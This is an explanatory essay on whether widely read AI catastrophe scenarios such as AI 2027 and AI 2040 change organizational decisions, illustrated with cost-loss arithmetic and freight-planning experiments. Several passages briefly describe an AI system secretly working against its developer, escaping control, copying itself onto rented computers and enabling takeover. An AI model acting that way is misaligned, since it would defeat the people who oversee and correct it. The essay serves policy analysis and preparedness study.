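# Do Widely Circulated AI Catastrophe Scenarios Change What Organizations Decide?

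## What are these scenarios, and what would count as changing a decision?

An AI scenario describes how the future could unfold as artificial intelligence improves, so that readers can think it through. Some scenarios are also predictions. Since 2025, a few have reached readers far outside the AI field, including ministers, company executives and investors. The best known is *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and, within about a year, far surpass human ability. US Vice President JD Vance read it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) noted.

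Knowing that a vice president read a scenario is not enough to know what his government did because of it. People can read a scenario, talk about it and believe it while the organization they run carries on as before. To find out whether anything changed, we first need to be clear about what these scenarios are, and then about what counts as changing a decision.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set out their best guess at how AI would develop. Daniel Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in August 2021 which, by the team's account, got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI later hired him. He left in mid-2024 and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland,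 Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety and policy, the Harvard student Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material as a readable story.

The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (sessions in which participants play decision-makers in an imagined crisis) and on comments from more than 100 people. The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose competitors trail it by three to nine months.

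*AI 2027* has two endings. The "race" ending came first and was written without a particular outcome in mind. A more hopeful "slowdown" ending followed, starting from roughly the same premises. In the slowdown ending, the company catches its own AI system working against it, and a committee cuts off the memory that the system's copies share. In the race ending, the system succeeds. The slowdown ending is hopeful only by comparison. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) sums up the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

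Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that the text was not a recommendation and that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards better futures. These aims conflict because, if enough readers act on the warning, the predicted events will not happen and the forecast will look wrong even though the warning worked.

The AI Futures Project published the successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean from the first team wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead. The announcement describes the scenario as "what we think should happen" rather than a prediction, but says it is plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040 through a deal that each side can verify. Several companies in several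 countries then develop AI slowly and disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Even with this slowdown, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

*AI 2040* also sketches other plans more briefly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes Plan B as the fallback if China insists on racing. The plan is to continue developing AI as slowly as possible without losing the lead, and to try to slow China down.

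Semafor reported objections to the plan from people who want AI to advance faster and who reject the premise that superintelligence would destroy humanity. A commenter on the announcement instead thought the plan was too weak, because it would let researchers keep publishing ideas that might make a dangerous system cheap to build. Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would probably damage the public's ability to judge the risks, but that he was open to them if there were the political will. He told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing, even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

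*AI 2040* recommends particular actions, so an observer can check whether a government took them. The effects of *AI 2027* are harder to identify because it makes no specific recommendations, and almost any precaution that someone took after April 2025 could appear to be its result.

### Forecasts, stories, sets and exercises

A forecast gives the probability of a defined event by a date, so it can be scored afterwards. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts separately from its stories, and the current ones date from 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development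 by much. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author.

The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. In August the most bullish author, Kokotajlo, had given the same milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

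A single-story scenario, such as *AI 2027*, follows one path in detail, which makes it easy to picture but also easy to misread as a forecast. The AI Futures Project's reply to critics, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), uses an example to show why this is a misreading. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass unrest would each slow AI down, and each has a 30% chance of happening, a story that always follows the likelier outcome leaves out all three. Yet if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The most likely single story is therefore faster than its authors expect overall. Their mode for human-level AI (the single likeliest year) was 2027, while their medians (the years by which they thought it as likely as not) were somewhat later.

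Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, check it against events as one would a forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised that to 70–90%. The November update found that the share of the speed-up due to AI itself, about 1.7 times the historical pace on METR's figures, was five months ahead of the scenario.

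Anyone studying the effects of *AI 2027* has to keep its successive forecast dates apart. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a revised forecast in which AI would code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence would arrive in 2034. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. An official who learned of the scenario from the January headline and another who learned of it in November took away quite different messages, though the plot of the story on the website stayed the same. Knowing that an official has read *AI 2027* therefore doesn't establish which timeline she took from it.

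A set of contrasting scenarios describes several deliberately different futures instead of only the most likely one. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote five that vary in how fast AI progresses and how far a few developers dominate it. In one of them, "The Plateau", progress stalls for lack of data. CFG tested its drafts on a panel of outside experts and informally compared notes with existing efforts, including *AI 2027*. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, written to help policymakers plan, scores its scenarios on six dimensions, including capability, job displacement, security and international cooperation. With a set like this, unlike with a single scenario, planners can compare how policies would fare in different futures and see which hold up in all of them.

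In a tabletop exercise, participants make decisions, other players respond, and nobody writes the ending beforehand. The AI Futures Project used such exercises to develop *AI 2027* and then offered them to people working on AI policy. Evidence that an exercise changed a decision is not evidence that reading *AI 2027* did.

Scenarios also differ in what happens. In a takeover scenario, AI systems, or a few people using them, gain control that others cannot reverse. Both endings of *AI 2027* fit this description, including the slowdown ending, in which a small group ends up with power. A transition scenario describes rapid economic, political or military change, with or without a takeover. Examples are *AI 2040* and the Citrini scenario, an investment-research firm's story of an economic crisis caused by AI. This difference matters for decisions because a labour ministry can prepare for a country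 where 8% of adults have paid work, but any preparations for the years after a takeover would be useless. A takeover scenario is therefore relevant only to what the ministry does beforehand.

### From reading to commitment

There are several steps between opening a scenario and acting on it, and a reader can stop at any of them. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical energy ministry that is considering manual backup controls for its electricity grid, in case an AI-run cyberattack disables the digital ones.

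| Step | What happens in the ministry | What an outsider could find |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the text | An adviser puts a summary of *AI 2027* in the minister's weekend papers | A reading list, a remark in an interview |
| Talk | The minister mentions the scenario in a speech on grid security | The speech |
| Belief | The head of grid security raises her estimate of such an attack by 2030 from 10% to 30% | Usually nothing, unless someone asked her before and after |
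| Judgement about an option | Her team, which rejected the backup controls last year as too expensive, now ranks them first | Two versions of an options paper |
| Commitment | The ministry signs a contract for the controls and requires grid operators to install them | A budget line, a new rule |
| Persistence of the commitment | Two budgets and one new minister later, the controls work and crews still practise using them | Accounts, inspection reports |

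The ministry gives something up only at the commitment row. Everything above that row demands little of the ministry and, apart from private beliefs and internal papers, is easy to see from outside, which is why accounts of a scenario's influence so often consist of reader counts and speeches. Within weeks of publication, *AI 2027* had drawn almost a million visitors to its website, and the team had spoken at Harvard and at OpenAI. Those facts are evidence of exposure and talk, but they aren't evidence either way about the lower half of the table.

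The steps need not come in this order. A minister may decide to buy the controls, then read the scenario and quote it in the speech announcing them. A change of belief also doesn't always change which option someone chooses, because an official can become much more worried and still find that her existing plan is the best one available.

A scenario changes a decision if an organization would have made a different commitment of money, staff, rules or timing without it. The change counts even if it has little effect. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Lifland estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought that figure slightly too low. The delay was still a commitment about timing, but it counts as a decision change only if it would have been different without a scenario, which is hard to establish.

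### Why the cause is hard to find

We cannot observe what would have happened in 2026 without *AI 2040*. The scenario appeared in the same month as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. If a government had taken up the idea that autumn, it could have got it from the scenario, the employees, lobbying behind either, or watching what the latest models could do. Axios noted at the time that the Trump administration had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. A text cannot have started a shift that was already under way when it appeared, though it may have sped it up.

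Readers also influence the scenarios. Dozens of specialists in AI governance commented on drafts of *AI 2027*. If one of them later advises a ministry to do something that resembles the story, the idea may have originally been the adviser's.

Leaders also cite texts that support what they already wanted. Suppose the invented grid team had requested its backup controls three years in a row, then attached *AI 2027* to the request in the fourth year and won approval. The scenario may have made the difference, or the request may have been about to succeed anyway, and the announcement would read the same in both cases. People can also be sincere but wrong about what changed their minds. Mowshowitz complained that many of those who revised their expectations after the METR report were "fixing their failure to update previously", since the evidence had been there for months. If he is right, the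 report they credit for the change was partly a prompt to accept earlier evidence.

Confidentiality hides much of the remaining evidence. Cabinet papers, security assessments and board minutes may stay closed for decades, and some decisions, especially decisions not to act, leave no written record. A lack of public evidence is therefore only a weak sign that a scenario had no effect, and it gives no reason to think that the scenario had one.

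Before-and-after measurements and comparison groups would provide better evidence than speeches and reader counts. A grid team, for example, could write down its probabilities and rank its spending options before reading a scenario, then do both again afterward. This would catch changes that people would not remember, but a new AI model released between the two measurements could produce the same shift. To rule that out, half of a group of officials, chosen at random, could read the scenario while the other half reads a plain briefing with the same facts and no story. News reaches both halves, so a difference between them comes from the storytelling. This test is now hard to run with *AI 2027* because many of the people who matter most have read it or heard the plot, so a new scenario would work better.

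The remaining kind of evidence is a document, written before the decision or at the time, that gives the reason for it. An options paper is strong evidence if it names the scenario, explains which assessment the scenario changed, and differs from last year's version in ways that match that change. A foreword that quotes the scenario is weak evidence, and so is a memoir.

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts come close to this standard. They include dated probabilities from August and November, and a statement that the METR report was the biggest single reason for the difference. They have no comparison group, but they are an unusually complete record of people changing their minds. However, they record only beliefs and the advice that followed from them, with no link to a budget or rule.

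## Why can the same scenario call for different decisions in different organizations?

A scenario can change what people expect without giving their organization a reason to change its budget. Whether it does depends on how much the organization would lose if the scenario happened and what it could do about it. For example, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program once sent larger insurers a description of a hypothetical attack in which a car bomb scatters radioactive material over part of Atlanta. Each insurer estimated its own losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical bills. An accurate estimate could have been large for an insurer with many policies in central Atlanta and close to zero for one that mainly covered farms in Iowa.

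In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use this exercise as a model for estimating AI risks. They point out that it has insurers report mainly their total losses, not changes to their premiums. To base a decision on those losses, an insurer would also need to know how likely the attack is, what a precaution would cost and how much of the loss it would prevent.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

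Suppose an organization can take a precaution that costs C. Without it, the organization loses L if a harmful event happens. The precaution prevents a share e of that loss, and the organization thinks the event has probability p.

Without the precaution, the organization expects to lose pL. With it, the organization pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

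C + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which simplifies to C < peL, or

p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which the precaution is worth taking. A scenario that changes only p gives an organization a reason to decide differently only if it moves p across that threshold. An official whose estimate rises from 10% to 30% should not change her decision if her threshold is 1% or 40%.

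### One scenario, three organizations

In this invented example, three organizations read a scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer's control and the authorities shut down a large AI supplier for a month to contain it. Each organization raises its estimate of the chance that this will happen in the next five years from 2% to 5%. An AI laboratory is considering moving its training runs onto isolated computers. An energy ministry is considering manual backup controls for the electricity grid. A firm that runs payrolls for other companies is considering training staff to calculate pay without AI. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

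| Organization | Cost of the precaution (C) | Loss it would prevent (eL) | Threshold | Expected saving at 2% | Expected saving at 5% | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 20 | 500 | 4% | 10 | 25 | Only after the scenario |
| Ministry | 5 | 500 | 1% | 10 | 25 | Before and after |
| Payroll firm | 10 | 100 | 10% | 2 | 5 | Neither before nor after |
| Payroll firm, after checking its suppliers | 10 | 300 | 3.3% | 6 | 15 | Only after the scenario |

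The laboratory changes its decision. The ministry was already buying the backup controls and continues to do so, so a count of decision changes would find none there, however alarmed the minister now is. The payroll firm is right to do nothing, although its inaction would look just like complacency from outside.

The last row shows how the decision changes when the firm examines its own position. The firm had estimated the loss from a month without the supplier at 125, because it thought that only its customer-service chat depended on AI. Trained staff would prevent 80% of that loss, or 100. Then an employee goes through the contracts and finds that the firm's three pay-calculation programs, bought from three different vendors, all run on the same supplier's model. The loss rises to 375 and the preventable part to 300, so the threshold falls to 3.3%, which is low enough that the firm should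 now act.

The firm changed its decision because of both the scenario and the contract check. With the new loss figure but the old probability of 2%, the expected saving is 6, which is less than the cost of 10. With the new probability but the old loss figure, it is only 5. The scenario did change the decision, since the firm would have decided differently without it, but a manager who gives it all the credit overlooks the contract check.

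A generic scenario mainly changes the estimate of p, because it is written without knowledge of the firm's contracts. Tailoring it involves re-estimating C, e and L, and can reveal precautions that nobody had considered. The two effects can overlap, since a vivid generic account of a supplier going offline may prompt the employee to check the contracts. The arithmetic can't show whether organizations that tailor their scenarios make better decisions in practice; that would take experiments and field studies.

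### What a forecast leaves out

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They produced the review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for RAND, an American policy research organization. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

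They also argue more generally that identical forecasts can lead to different decisions, because decision-makers differ in their objectives, available actions, limits on money and authority, and tolerance for risk. A government official and a venture capitalist, for example, may weigh security against innovation differently. So two organizations could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about how bad a given loss would be.

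Sarma and colleagues also think decision-makers have historically made too little use of forecasts partly because a forecast does not show how a decision would affect the outcome. Someone who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular action would make it less likely. This explanation is plausible, but they cite no evidence for it in the summary where they state it.

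In the cost-loss rule, a forecast alone gives p, the probability of the loss, but not e, the share of that risk an action would remove. Sarma and colleagues propose asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. The payroll firm could ask how likely it is to miss a payday with and without staff training. If the answers are 4% and 20%, training removes four fifths of the risk, so e is 0.8. Sarma and colleagues add that ad hoc efforts rarely get forecasts into plans, and that senior officials will probably have to direct the work.

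A forecast might go unused for the less worrying reason that it doesn't raise the probability above an organization's threshold for acting. If the forecast raises the probability from 2% to 5% and the threshold is 10%, the organization is right not to act on it. Researchers who count how often forecasts lead to action would need to know the thresholds before calling the result underuse.

Whether a precaution is worth buying depends on when the danger arrives as well as how probable it is. If the ministry needs three years to install its backup controls and the attack comes after one, the controls prevent nothing, so e is zero and no probability is high enough to justify buying them. A scenario that predicts an earlier danger can thus make a slow precaution less worthwhile, even as it makes readers more anxious to do something. Sarma and colleagues write that whether human-level AI arrives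 in 2027 or 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence". This seems wrong for some precautions, and elsewhere in the review they accept that many of their own proposed preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

### Where the rule runs into trouble

The rule needs a value for p, and nobody has a well-founded one for advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answers to two similar-sounding questions were 69 years apart: 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour.

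If credible estimates of the probability of the supplier shutdown run from 2% to 20%, the ministry can act without settling which is right, because all of them are above its 1% threshold. The firm's threshold is 3.3%, which falls within that range, so its decision depends on which estimate it accepts.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, think governments rely too heavily on ranking AI risks by likelihood and impact. The British government's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead, or that assessors think less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues argue that novel AI risks fall into this gap. Even a correct ranking may not help much. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms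 could spread. The researchers propose supplementing such rankings by writing many different scenarios, weighting them equally, and looking for capabilities that would help in a large share of them.

This removes explicit probabilities, but the choice of scenarios still determines how much each kind of threat counts, as Mengesha and colleagues concede. They give the example of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning. Twelve concerned terrorism, so a capability that helped only against terrorists would have looked useful in 80% of them. They argue that a planner who states in advance how she chose the scenarios at least makes her bias visible.

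Organizations also count only their own losses. Suppose the escaped system would do preventable damage of 500 to the laboratory and 50,000 to everyone else. The threshold is 20/500, or 4%, for the laboratory's owners and 20/50,500, or about 0.04%, for society as a whole. At a probability of 2%, the laboratory is right by its own accounts to leave its training runs where they are, but everyone else has good reason to object. A more frightening scenario would not reliably close a gap that large. Liability, compulsory insurance or regulation would close it by changing what the laboratory stands to lose. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines one such arrangement, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

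The rule works poorly when the possible loss is very large. If L is the end of humanity, the threshold for almost any precaution is close to zero, so the rule justifies them all. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any amount of precautionary spending this way. Too much caution also does harm, but the harm is hard to see because, as they put it, "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". The rule can also lead an organization to take too few precautions. It treats a 5% chance of losing 375 as equivalent to a certain loss of about 19, but losing 375 would bankrupt a firm with reserves of 200, while losing 19 would barely affect it. Such a firm should act at a lower probability than its threshold suggests.

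Finally, the rule compares acting now with never acting, but an organization can usually also wait and decide later. Suppose the payroll firm expects to learn within a year whether the true probability is 0% or 10%, and thinks these equally likely, so its estimate today is 5%. Training staff now has an expected net benefit of 0.05 × 300 − 10, or 5. If the shutdown cannot happen during that first year, waiting has an expected net benefit of 10, because the firm has a 50% chance of finding no danger and spending nothing, and a 50% chance of buying a precaution with a net benefit of 0.10 × 300 − 10, or 20. If the firm had to reserve places on a training course now to have the choice next year, it should be willing to pay up to 5 for the reservation, even though the reservation itself prevents no losses.

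Some precautions are worth taking at any p. If trained staff would also save the firm 10 during ordinary computer failures, the training is in effect free. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prioritize such investments, which in their view include technical expertise in AI and the ability to evaluate new systems.

### Tailoring a scenario, step by step

To tailor a scenario, an organization should first pick out the events that would affect it. Most events in *AI 2027* would not directly affect a payroll firm. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) automates this selection. A user describes a subject as a set of possible events, each with conditions and effects, and lists the organization's "concerns", the things it cares about. The program then searches for chains of events up to a chosen length and rejects any that leave all the concerns as they were at the start.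 It also rejects chains that end the way the organization already expected. A chain of events that would surprise one organization may therefore be useless to another, which is another reason the same scenario influences some readers and not others.

In one test, researchers imagined a European manufacturer that gets parts from Asia through the Suez Canal and is concerned about its stock of them. Using shipping data and news up to the end of 2020, and allowing five events per story, the program produced three outcomes. These covered the blockage of the canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the production stoppages of January 2024. The researchers did not count the blockage as a success because they had used it to set the program's threshold for a closed route. The program also cannot come up with an event that its user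 has not described, which would be a serious handicap in scenarios about AI.

The relevance test also misses some relevant stories because it depends only on how a story ends. If a manufacturer runs out of parts for two months and then restocks, it ends where it began, so the program would discard the story even though the manufacturer's managers would want to hear it.

After choosing the events, the organization has to trace how each one would lead to harm. Touzet and colleagues reviewed the methods that nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries use for this and worked out how to apply them to AI. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards. For the payroll firm, thousands of people go unpaid only if the pay programs stop and nobody can calculate pay another way before payday. An event tree works forwards from a starting event. In one of their examples, a company releases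 a model that is very good at writing fraudulent emails. The branches then depend on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences catch them, and whether they get into critical infrastructure, with outcomes ranging from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The energy ministry's manual controls would matter only at the last branch.

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree, with the critical event in the middle. Organizations sit at different places on it. The laboratory can act on the causes of an escape and make it less likely, while the payroll firm can only reduce the harm it suffers afterwards. The same algebra applies to both organizations, but they need different measures.

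Touzet and colleagues stress that scenarios without estimates cannot support trade-offs, and that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect how events depend on one another. The payroll firm could easily make the same mistake. If it signs a standby contract with another AI supplier, and each supplier has an independent 5% chance of a shutdown, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But after an AI system escapes, a government may well shut down every large supplier at once. The chance of losing both is then close to 5%, and the contract is nearly worthless.

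Who makes these estimates also matters. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should write the scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters should judge how often such events would happen and what they would cost. In their model, an imagined kind of event happens at a rate λ and costs ξ on average, so the expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who relies on past events, and notices the imagined kind only with probability π, will underestimate the annual loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. For a disaster that costs 375 and happens once a century, an analyst with a one-in-five chance of noticing it will underestimate the annual loss by an average of 3.

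They also expect the separation to calm people down, since an underwriter who did not write a terrifying story finds it easier to say that it will almost never happen. That holds only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues find that when underwriters are no calmer, the process can set off a false alarm, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to dilute a bad estimate. Their argument is mathematical and they did not test it in a real organization. Nobody can check an estimate for an event that has not happened.

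The organization then lists its pending decisions. The payroll firm might be due to renew its main AI contract in March and to set its training budget in May. This step is easy to skip, and a scenario can pass *Polyscene*'s relevance test without bearing on any decision. For governments, Mengesha and colleagues start instead from what the state would need to be able to do. They argue that planners can work this out for a wide range of futures but cannot accurately assess and compare the risks. If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers tomorrow, who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power would that agency have to make the computers' owner switch them off? They criticize the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* for exploring possible worlds but stopping short of questions like these.

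The next step is to test each option against each scenario. Mengesha and colleagues collected 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and listed 65 government capabilities. For each pairing, a rater decides whether the capability would apply, whether the government could deploy it in time without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. It might want capabilities that help in many futures without doing much harm, or only those that could stop a crisis outright.

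The researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. Getting institutions to mobilize and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which mobilizing institutions passed in just 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use passed in 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. The researchers say they hold these results lightly because they did the ratings themselves. The choice of rule often made little difference, which may be the more useful finding because it would mean that officials who disagree about risk could still agree on what to do first. Confirming this would require a much larger panel of raters.

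The payroll firm has fewer options and can test them with the cost-loss rule. Suppose the standby contract costs 2 and would prevent 150 of the 375 loss, or 40%, allowing for the chance that both suppliers go down together. Its threshold is then 1.3%, so the firm should have signed it even when it put the probability at 2%. The scenario makes no difference to this decision, because checking the contracts was enough. With the contract in place, training staff as well would prevent a further 150 and cost a further 8, if the firm cuts the programme down to what the contract doesn't cover. That gives a threshold of 5.3%, so at a probability of 5% the firm should hold off on the training. The training looked worthwhile when the only alternative was doing nothing, but it no longer does when compared with the cheaper contract.

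The firm's estimate is so close to 5.3% that it ought to decide now what would make it reconsider. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave such triggers out of their method, and list this among its limits. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They would tie security measures to demonstrated AI capabilities, and changes in employment policy to labour market conditions. Even so, they think governments should set up the systems for supporting displaced workers beforehand, because legislation and administration take years.

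They are wary of tripwires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means once a system has crossed it. This suggests a modest trigger for the payroll firm. If any government orders a large AI supplier to shut down, even for a day, the managers will meet within a week and estimate p again. If the new figure is above 5.3% and there is still time to train the staff, they will pay for the training.

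## Do scenarios change experts' judgements when this is tested?

Under the cost-loss rule, a scenario should change a decision only if it moves an estimate across a threshold. Few researchers have tested whether experienced planners respond to scenarios in anything like that way. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. They ran three of their own with professionals who plan, run or rely on freight transport.

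### The freight workshops

The experiments were part of a project on American freight infrastructure. The researchers used the same four contrasting scenarios in day-long workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. Each host wanted advice on priorities for the next 30 years and brought its own list of possible investments, such as highways, rail lines and port facilities. The hosts tested their own options against each of these generic scenarios, which the researchers did not rewrite for them.

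The organizers invited experts for their knowledge of the region, including owners of freight carriers, transport executives at large firms and government planners. A few days before the workshop, each expert answered an online questionnaire. At the state department and the port, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of employers similar across groups, and sent each expert a brochure describing it.

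On the day, each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what the region would need in that future. Each expert then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three as wasteful. The experts answered the original questionnaire again, individually and anonymously. After lunch, the groups came together, watched all the scenario videos and heard how the others had voted and why. They looked for investments that did well in most futures and badly in none, then filled in the questionnaire a last time. This let the researchers compare each expert's opinion before any scenario, after one and after several.

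### How much the experts changed their minds

At the state department, which was considering 16 investments, 189 of 343 judgements (55%) had changed by the end of the day. At the port, which was considering 15 investments, 198 of 285 judgements (70%) had changed. Average confidence at the port barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty. At the state department, the spread of answers across the four confidence levels did not change significantly either.

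The 55% and 70% figures may overstate how often the scenarios changed experts' judgements, because the researchers counted any change in either the recommendation or the confidence in it. An expert who feels about 80% sure could tick "70–80%" one day and "80–90%" the next without having learned anything. The port's seven-point scale left more room for this than the state department's four-point one, which may partly explain its higher figure. Random inconsistency would also produce many individual changes and a flat average. To measure it, the researchers would have needed a control group that answered the same questionnaires but spent the day on something else, which was not possible because the agencies were using the workshops for real planning.

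The direction of the changes is better evidence. The researchers used each group's votes to classify the investments as useful, wasteful or neither in that group's scenario. After the morning session, the port's experts had changed 288 of 404 judgements. When they changed their judgement of a useful investment, they became more favourable to it 63% of the time (39 of 62), compared with 31% for wasteful investments (22 of 70) and 48% for the rest. If the changes were only random inconsistency, their direction would not depend on the scenario in this way. The state department's results were similar.

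The scenario's effect is weaker than the headline percentages suggest. Of the 132 changed judgements about investments that were clearly useful or wasteful, 87 moved in the direction the scenario implied and 45 moved the other way.

The scenario may not fully account for those 87, either. Only one group discussed each scenario, and the same people voted and filled in the questionnaires. A persuasive rail executive could have raised both the group's vote for a rail line and its members' private opinions of it, whichever scenario they were discussing. The data cannot separate her influence from the scenario's. Each expert also judged many investments, and one person's answers tend to be correlated, so the result is less certain than the reported significance level (p < 0.001) implies.

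Experts who were surest beforehand changed their judgements least often. At the state department, 36% of the judgements made with the highest confidence changed after one scenario, compared with 73% of the others. At the port, the figures were 37% and 76%. Phadnis and his co-authors suggest that people may discount a scenario that conflicts with what they already expect. They also note that some of the gap could come from the study's design, because an expert who is already certain that the port needs a rail link cannot give a higher rating when the scenario supports it. If the rest of the gap is real, scenarios are least likely to change the minds of the people who most need to reconsider, such as a minister who is certain that AI is a bubble.

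### More flexible plans

At the federal agency, the researchers instead asked 27 experts to choose one of four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. The least flexible strategy was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for each type of infrastructure and choose projects later.

| Strategy | Before any scenario | After several scenarios |
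|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
| 2 | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| 3 | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4 (most flexible) | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

This result comes closest to what advocates of scenario planning promise. Someone who has spent a day considering several incompatible futures has good reason to avoid a plan that suits only one of them. However, participants were told in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, and they may have guessed which answer the organizers hoped to see. Without a control group, it is hard to know how much this affected their answers.

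Half of the choices were still for specific projects. Phadnis and his co-authors suggest that the experts may have wanted to start building regardless of what the future held because American infrastructure was in such poor condition, or that scenarios may have only limited power to make people more flexible.

The experiment can show that the experts' preferences changed, but not that they changed for the better, because a more flexible plan isn't always a better one. Waiting made sense for the payroll firm in the earlier example, but a port that keeps its options open for 15 years can lose a lot of business to a rival that has already built its terminal.

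### From a recommendation to an investment

The workshops were closer to real decisions than most research on scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, describe the scenarios as more than demonstrations, because the participating companies and agencies planned to use the results. But the experiments measured recommendations, not commitments. An executive who recommended a rail line would lose nothing if it went unused, and she might be more careful, or more stubborn, if her own budget were at stake.

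The last questionnaire came at the end of the workshop, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted until the next planning meeting. The experts also used the scenarios only once. Royal Dutch Shell, the oil company that brought scenario planning into business, uses scenarios continually, and repeated use could either strengthen the effect or weaken it. The 2014 paper calls for longer studies to find out.

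It is also unclear which part of the workshop changed the experts' judgements, because no group only read a scenario or only discussed the investments. In a small related experiment by Shearer (2013), one group of participants thought their scenarios better captured the concerns behind their pending decisions. Shearer takes this as support for connecting distant futures to the present. The result is evidence of what participants found relevant, but not of what they would have chosen.

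### What this means for a single vivid story

The researchers assigned each expert one of four contrasting scenarios at random, regardless of how likely it was. Experts tended to shift their judgements to fit the scenario they received, even though the four could not all be the most likely. A shift after reading one scenario is therefore not evidence that the scenario is probable.

This is a problem for anyone who reads *AI 2027* and no other scenario. An official might come to favour emergency powers to shut down a runaway AI system, which would be valuable in that story, and lose interest in a ten-year retraining programme, which would be pointless in it. If she had instead read CFG's "The Plateau", in which AI progress stalls, she might have come to favour the retraining programme and lost interest in the emergency powers, and she could defend either set of recommendations sincerely and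 in detail.

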